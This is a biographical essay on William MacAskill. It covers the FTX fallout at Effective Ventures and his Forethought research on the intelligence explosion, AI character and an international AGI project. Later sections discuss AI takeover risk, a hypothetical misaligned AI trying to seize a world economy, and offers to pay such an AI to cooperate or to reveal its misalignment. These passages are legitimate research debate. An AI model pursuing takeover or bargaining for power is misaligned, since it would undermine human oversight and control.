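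When FTX collapsed, MacAskill was a trustee of Effective Ventures, an adviser to the Future Fund and the best-known advocate of effective altruism. His roles as trustee and adviser limited what he could say as an advocate, just when the movement's members wanted an explanation. He now wishes he had enlarged the board and left it as early as 2017 or 2018.

In mid-2023 he made a wider argument for separating such roles. In *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA*, MacAskill (2023) wrote that EA was in "the worst of both worlds" because it looked to many people like a single organisation but lacked the coordination and clear lines of authority of one. Some power was concentrated, since Open Philanthropy supplied about 70% of the money for building the movement and EV housed most of the work. But nobody owned the name "effective altruism" or was in charge of the whole. People who saw a gap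 often wrongly assumed that someone at the centre was dealing with it.

EA could solve this by centralising or decentralising. A central body could prevent duplicated work and deal better with people who harm the movement, and it would be easier to break up later than to create from scattered groups. But it might entrench the founders' mistakes and shut out competitors. It would also have little power, since it could not stop anyone from starting a project and calling it EA. MacAskill leaned towards decentralisation, mainly because he doubted that centralising would work. His rough model was academic philosophy, where journals, conferences and job boards serve the whole field but none of them runs it.

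He applied the argument to himself, planning to leave the EV board once it had more capacity, to stop giving the opening and closing talks at EA conferences for a while, and to distance himself from the idea that he was "the face" of EA, which the publicity for *What We Owe the Future* had strengthened. He wrote that often nobody is formally responsible for what goes wrong in EA, and worried that readers would think the movement's leaders were disowning responsibility. His statement fairly describes a loose movement, but not EV, whose trustees were legally responsible for everything it hosted.

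MacAskill resigned as a trustee on 21 September 2023. He had meant to stay until the board found replacements, but recruitment was slow. EV's UK charity explained in *Will MacAskill has stepped down as trustee of EV UK* that staying on made little sense because he was still recused from much of the board's business. He planned to spend more time on research. Beckstead left the board as well. Some readers welcomed both departures, and one thought they should have come earlier because the conflicts were so serious. The criticism is fair. MacAskill had waited ten months to avoid leaving the board short of people, but he was recused from most of its urgent work during that time.

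### The investigations and the settlement

Soon after the collapse, EV hired the American law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX and Alameda. A former federal prosecutor led the investigation, which included dozens of interviews and a review of tens of thousands of messages and documents. Mintz finished in September 2023, and EV announced the result that December. The firm found no evidence that anyone at EV, including trustees and the leaders of hosted projects, had known about the criminal fraud. Testimony at the trial supports this finding, since three of Bankman-Fried's former colleagues said that only they and he knew.

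EV published this conclusion but not the report behind it. It said that publishing the details could expose people who had spoken in confidence and waive its legal privilege, the right to keep communications with its lawyers out of court. Without the report, the published finding does not settle the dispute between TIME and MacAskill, which is about warnings rather than knowledge of a crime. MacAskill and an EV spokesperson had declined to answer TIME's questions in March 2023 because the investigation was under way.

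EV announced a settlement with the FTX bankruptcy estate at the same time. EV's two charities paid $26.8 million, equal to all they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The UK charity's share was about $4.2 million. EV used money that had come from FTX, or that other donors had agreed could go towards the settlement, so it would not need to use new gifts to its projects. Some projects had also been relying on grants that FTX had promised but never paid, and so were spending money that EV had not allocated to them.

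The Charity Commission opened its own inquiry in December 2022 and reported in May 2024. It found that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" to protect the charity's money after the collapse. It was more critical of how they had run the charity before then. MacAskill and Beckstead had roles at both the charity and the FTX Foundation, so it was sometimes unclear which one they were acting for. New trustees did not have to declare possible conflicts until October 2022, and nobody had formal training in handling them. The charity had not kept to its financial policies as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

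The Commission found no evidence that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests or that conflicts of interest over FTX money had gone unmanaged. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed this as a finding of "no wrongdoing". That is a reasonable reading, but the board was responsible for the weaknesses, and MacAskill had been on it since the charity was founded.

### Why he stayed silent, and the case for a wider inquiry

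MacAskill drafted a public post shortly after the collapse, but his lawyers opposed it because they had often seen people harm themselves by talking about live cases. They expected things to be clearer by January 2023, then kept moving the date. By March he had written a post and felt ready to publish it. Mintz objected that it could influence what other witnesses told the investigators, and MacAskill recalls that the firm might have resigned if he had published it. EV generally followed Mintz's advice. He finally discussed FTX at length in podcasts and forum comments in April 2024, after the investigation and the settlement were complete.

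In the first months, EV required central approval for any public comment on FTX, because a careless remark about one project could lead to a lawsuit against the charity that housed them all. Its US chief executive later judged that the policy had been too strict and had damaged trust, but was unsure whether adopting it had been a mistake. The legal advice was probably sound for MacAskill personally, but a charity also has to consider its members' trust, which its lawyers had little reason to weigh.

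Readers of *Personal reflections on FTX* asked for an investigation that would cover more than who knew about the crimes. One argued that EA had given FTX people, money and good publicity, and that EA's ideas may have helped FTX's leaders justify the fraud. Others wanted to know what checks Beckstead and MacAskill made before joining the Future Fund, and whether they knew that FTX had no functioning board. MacAskill now thinks that knowing how badly FTX was governed would have helped far more than better sharing of opinions about Bankman-Fried.

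EV decided against a further inquiry. Its US chief executive argued that journalists and the courts had already uncovered a great deal, and that people who knew more would talk only if investigators kept their evidence anonymous, which would leave sceptics unconvinced. Mintz's investigation and related work had cost over $750,000 in legal fees. These are good objections to a general inquiry into EA and FTX, but they are weaker against a narrow inquiry into who received which warnings and how they responded, because few people were involved and several have already spoken publicly.

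### The break-up of Effective Ventures

In November 2022 EV hosted eleven projects and three independent researchers. They shared EV's legal risks, so a claim over one project's donations could affect all of them, and EV's volunteer trustees had little time for each. Most of the projects wanted to leave. MacAskill's essay had predicted that about half would leave within a year or two, but in November 2023, two months after he left the board, the trustees decided that all the projects should leave.

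Giving What We Can became independent of Effective Ventures (EV) on 31 August 2024, according to *Giving What We Can is now its own legal entity*. According to EV's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025), the Centre for the Governance of AI left in November 2024, Forethought (where MacAskill now works) in February 2025, and 80,000 Hours in March 2025. EV also wrote £8.6 million off the value of Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford that it had bought in 2022, and then sold it for £6 million.

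CEA has taken the longest to leave EV. It planned to merge with EA Funds, which makes grants to EA projects, and *EA Funds and CEA are merging* gave 1 July 2025 as the target date for the two to leave EV together. They merged on that date but stayed in EV. In early 2026, CEA's leaders wrote in *Building sustainable momentum* that it was the last project there and aimed to leave by the middle of the year. EV takes on no new projects and expects to wind down in 2026 or later.

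The new organisations still share some people. For example, 80,000 Hours' directors include Anna Weldon, CEA's chief operating officer and a former EV board member (*80,000 Hours has completed its spin-out and has new boards*). But the organisations no longer share a legal entity, so a claim against one does not automatically make the others liable.

MacAskill wrote in April 2024 that he had no formal responsibilities over any community organisation and would stay off boards for a while. He was not among EV's three UK trustees in 2025, and he chaired the Global Priorities Institute's advisory board until the institute closed that July. TIME listed him as an adviser to Longview in March 2023. He may still be one despite his 2024 statement, because advisers need not have formal responsibilities.

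## Forethought and research on the transition to AGI

### From Oxford to Forethought

When MacAskill left the EV board in September 2023, he wrote that he was researching trajectory changes. He was most interested in problems that would remain even if researchers aligned AI, making its goals match what people intend. These included whether digital minds could be sentient and the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would work out its values before making irreversible choices. He was also trying to judge how likely the next decade was to bring an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress that begins once AI systems do most of the research that improves AI. He had not yet chosen this research as his main work, and was also considering a podcast and a book on effective giving.

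MacAskill's Oxford post ended in 2024. Forethought's *William MacAskill* lists Oxford as a past post and gives his present title as senior research fellow, although a photo caption in Fortune's *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) still calls him an Oxford philosopher. His frequent co-author Tom Davidson is also a senior research fellow at Forethought. MacAskill previously directed an earlier organisation, the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research. The present Forethought, which left EV in February 2025, is a non-profit company called Forethought Research.

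### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and that some of the resulting decisions cannot wait for superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. They reject the view, held by many people who expect superintelligence, that everything depends on alignment. On that view, humanity loses control for good if alignment fails, and aligned AI can solve the other problems if it succeeds.

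MacAskill and Moorhouse start from the growth of AI's total research capacity. In early 2025, the computing power used to train the leading models was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given result to a third each year. Together these raised "effective" training compute more than tenfold a year. The cost of running a model of fixed ability was falling about as fast. Work that cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of text) in late 2022 cost about $0.04 by early 2025. Companies were also increasing the computing power available for running models about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying ten by 2.5, MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that the number of AI researchers of a given ability could grow 25-fold a year, compared with growth of about 4% a year in the number of human researchers.

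This makes little difference while AI does only a small share of research, but it matters once AI contributes as much as all human researchers together, a point they call parity. They think parity is likely within two decades and could come well within one.

To find out how much research a century in a decade would take, they use a standard model from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

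Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75 to account for people working at the same time partly duplicating each other's work, and β at 2.4 to account for ideas getting harder to find. Making progress ten times faster takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times as much effort. Keeping up that pace for ten years takes 40% more effort each year, which multiplies the effort needed by another 29. Research effort would therefore have to rise about 600-fold over the decade.

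They then project two scenarios for the decade after parity. In the conservative scenario, power shortages stop training runs from getting bigger. In the aggressive one, AI improves its own algorithms quickly enough for progress to keep accelerating, which they consider about as likely as not.

| Yearly growth | Trend in early 2025 | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5x | none | 2x |
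| Algorithmic efficiency | 3x | 2.5x | 5x |
| Compute for running models | 2.5x | 2x | 2.5x |
| AI research effort | at least 25x | 5x | 25x |
| AI research effort, total over ten years | | 10 million x | 100 trillion x |

Even the conservative version far exceeds the 600-fold requirement. In the model, it produces more than 300 years of progress in ten.

The main doubt is whether thinking can replace experiments. Drug trials take time however many researchers there are, and laboratories need equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance enough to raise the average across fields, and that AI could plan each experiment very carefully. To be cautious, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, which the conservative version still meets easily.

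In a footnote prompted by the economist Philip Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a less favourable case, in which extra researchers soon run out of useful things to do in parallel and progress rises only with the logarithm of their number. Ten million times the research effort would then raise the growth rate of technology to 19.6% a year, above the roughly 15% needed for a tenfold speed-up. This calculation doesn't allow for ideas getting harder to find, and they concede that the case for a tenfold speed-up is no longer clear once it does. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the returns to extra research effort, which nobody has measured on anything like this scale.

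The decade begins at parity, not in 2025, so the forecast cannot yet be tested directly. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite one trend that allows an earlier check. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that the length of the machine-learning tasks that leading models could generally complete was doubling about every seven months. If that continued, sometime between 2028 and 2031 AI would become able to automate many tasks that take an expert up to a month. Reaching that point would still not show how quickly better AI leads to new technology.

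### Which problems can wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse list the problems besides an AI takeover that such a decade would bring. One is new weapons, including engineered pathogens and drone swarms. They calculate that an insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth would fit in one large aircraft hangar. Another is the lasting AI-run dictatorship that Greaves and MacAskill had described in 2021. Governments would have to decide what rights digital minds should have without knowing whether they are conscious. The first country to exploit resources in space might gain a lead that no other could close.

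Competition could also reward whoever took the most risks, and AI could persuade people of falsehoods or leave them too suspicious to accept good advice. The list includes benefits society might fail to secure, such as widely shared wealth, and allows for developments nobody has imagined.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some of these problems can wait. Searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon do it far better, and they would leave most work on nanotechnology until later. They recommend early work in three situations:

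- **The problem arrives before AI can solve it.** People might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, for example, and would then control the superintelligence that came later.
- **The opportunity to act closes early.** Treaties take years to negotiate, and rules on asteroid mining could set precedents for the rest of space.
- **The work affects the help that AI will give.** It might make good AI advice available sooner, improve it or give more people access to it.

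Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything, but once one of them has won, it has little reason to share. The winner would also have a reason to break any earlier promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible would be very hard.

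The paper's critics have not always distinguished this argument from the usual one about AI takeover. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) quotes the paper's advice to start early while describing the case for treating subjugation by superintelligence as the most urgent problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse gave that advice while arguing against postponing work on every problem except alignment. AlgorithmWatch's examples suggest that funding had mostly followed the narrower focus on alignment. They include $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety research with that focus.

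### Better Futures

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, compares preventing catastrophe with improving the futures in which humanity survives. The series of essays, some written with Moorhouse or Trammell, uses a simple model:

expected value of the future ≈ S × F

S is the chance of surviving, and F ("flourishing") is how good the future is if humanity survives. Suppose, for illustration, that S is 80% and that a surviving future would on average achieve 10% of the best feasible value. The expected value is then 8% of the best. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 10%, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%. The second gain is 36 times as large. If F were 90%, however, removing the risks to survival would do more good.

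These figures compare only the size of the two problems. MacAskill and Trammell also consider how neglected and tractable each one is, and they conclude that improving flourishing is comparable in priority to improving the chance of survival.

The case therefore depends on F being low. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it is, because on most plausible moral views only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. Even a world most people would call a utopia could miss almost all of its potential. A rich and peaceful society might, for instance, create vast numbers of sentient digital minds and treat them as property. One precedent is factory farming, which grew as societies became richer and now kills more than 70 billion chickens a year.

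People who think a free and prosperous world is good enough can reject this way of measuring. They may agree that a far better world is possible but not see failing to reach it as a disaster on the scale of extinction.

A stronger objection is that even if the measure is right, people should still work on survival. If humanity survives, later generations will know more and can correct today's mistakes, so efforts to improve the future now will make little difference. MacAskill replies that society is unlikely to converge on the best values by default. Trade and compromise between people with different values would help, but he still expects the result to fall far short. He also argues that some near-term events will have lasting and predictable effects. This is plausible for a dictatorship run by loyal AI, because nobody would have the power to correct its mistakes. It is less convincing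 for smaller changes to laws or attitudes, where Thorstad's doubts about long-range prediction still apply.

### Viatopia

The reply creates a difficulty for MacAskill, because he cannot be confident which future to aim for if people may disagree about the best one even after long reflection. His answer is that society should aim for "viatopia", a state from which it can steer itself towards a truly good future, without choosing that future now. Forethought published an essay on the idea in January 2026.

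Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, interviewed MacAskill about the idea in February 2026. MacAskill contrasts it with utopianism, which risks making today's moral errors permanent, and with fixing obvious problems one at a time, which might miss a threat to humanity's survival. His model is the US Constitutional Convention, which settled how Americans would make decisions and left many of those decisions to them.

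Viatopia leaves open how widely to distribute power, whether AIs should have some of it, and when to make the largest decisions. These are among the most contested questions in politics, so agreeing on a process may be no easier than agreeing on a goal. MacAskill told Wiblin, however, that he is "very pro distribution of power", whereas many people worried about existential risk would accept a few powerful actors as the safest way through a dangerous period. He thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views, and that people who win total power tend to be worse than average.

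### The character of AI systems

In March 2026 MacAskill and Davidson published two papers on AI character, the personality and dispositions that companies give their models. MacAskill told Wiblin that if AI comes to do most of the world's work, including advising heads of state and running armies, choosing its character will be like choosing the personality of the entire workforce. He added that today's choices could set precedents for superintelligence.

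MacAskill describes a range from an AI that is wholly obedient, like a hammer, to one that pursues only its own goals. Current models already depart from obedience when they refuse to help make a biological weapon. He would go further and give AI "prosocial drives", so that it sometimes prompts users to consider other people or their own deeper aims, but he would not have it promote a particular moral view. Wiblin objected that many people would find it creepy if an AI weighed their request against its own plan to improve them, especially if they did not share its makers' values. MacAskill replied that the drives should be broad and uncontroversial. That works for obvious cases, but companies would still have to decide what counts as uncontroversial.

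MacAskill also wants AI to be risk-averse about resources. Suppose a misaligned AI has a 50% chance of seizing a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars. If it values every dollar equally, only an offer of more than $500 trillion would persuade it not to try. A risk-averse AI would accept a much smaller guaranteed sum, so people could pay it to cooperate or to reveal that it is misaligned. The AI would need to believe that they would pay, which is difficult when no court enforces contracts with AI and the offer might be a test. Developers would also have to reliably instil risk aversion in an AI whose other goals had turned out wrong.

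It is unclear how far companies have taken up these ideas. MacAskill told Wiblin that a handful of companies were deciding how AI would use its discretion. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, most had too few people working on character and mainly reacted to problems, and Google DeepMind reportedly had no dedicated team.

### An international AGI project and philanthropy

Forethought published MacAskill's series on an international AGI project in January 2026. He presents a project run by several democracies mainly as a safer alternative to one run by the United States alone, not necessarily as the ideal. As Wiblin summarises the argument, any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, but several are unlikely to do so together. Countries that jointly wrote the AI's constitution would also be less likely to make the AI loyal to one head of state.

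If five countries each had an independent 10% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five would do so would be 1 in 100,000. But the real risks are not independent, because the same technology would put pressure on every member. The project could also fail while most members were still democratic if the country housing the computers took control of them. The proposal is more convincing as an argument that a multinational project would be safer than a purely American one than as a guarantee against tyranny.

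In *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures*, a Forethought podcast episode from October 2026, MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor discussed why it could be valuable to spend charitable money on AI labour during the intelligence explosion, and why wealthy donors should consider delegating much of their giving. The falling cost of AI work is one reason to save some money, since a later dollar could buy far more research. MacAskill's test for early work is a reason to spend some now, because some opportunities will close.

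### Criticism of EA's ties to AI companies

EA has close ties to the companies building AGI. Nolan and Forlini report that many effective altruists have gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often on safety. The post *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* urges the movement to make the transition to a post-AGI society its mission, and to work on AI character, AI welfare and the concentration of power among humans as well as traditional AI safety. MacAskill made a similar case to Wiblin. Some of the work the post recommends, including the design of AI character, happens largely inside these companies.

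In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) makes two criticisms of EA: its ties to AI companies are too close, and it is too willing to let AI take control of the future. Hendrycks (2026) develops the second criticism in *Suicidal Compassion*, warning that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a universe full of happy AIs.

Two of Hendrycks's examples have ties to Forethought. The philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who has worked there, argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Davidson wrote that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover", though Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with democracy. Hendrycks does not attribute either view to MacAskill.

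The part of the charge about a deliberate handover does not fit MacAskill's published views well. He and Moorhouse call AI takeover a major and neglected risk, and warn that people might gradually give AI so much influence that they lose things they value. They also caution that some rights for digital minds could make a takeover easier. MacAskill did tell Wiblin that he expects people to hand more and more decisions to AI, but this was a forecast. His support for distributing power also counts against letting any one system rule, however good its values seem. Still, viatopia does not require permanent human control, so anyone who considers that essential will disagree with him.

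The charge of closeness to the industry is harder to assess, because some of MacAskill's proposals go against AI companies' interests and others serve them. He and Moorhouse suggest that AI researchers form a union and refuse to work for companies that cross certain red lines, before automation removes their bargaining power. They also discuss speeding up algorithmic progress now, so that less improvement is left for the intelligence explosion and its fastest phase is easier to manage. The companies would have commercial reasons to welcome this, and if the explosion were just as fast anyway, the world would have had less time to prepare.
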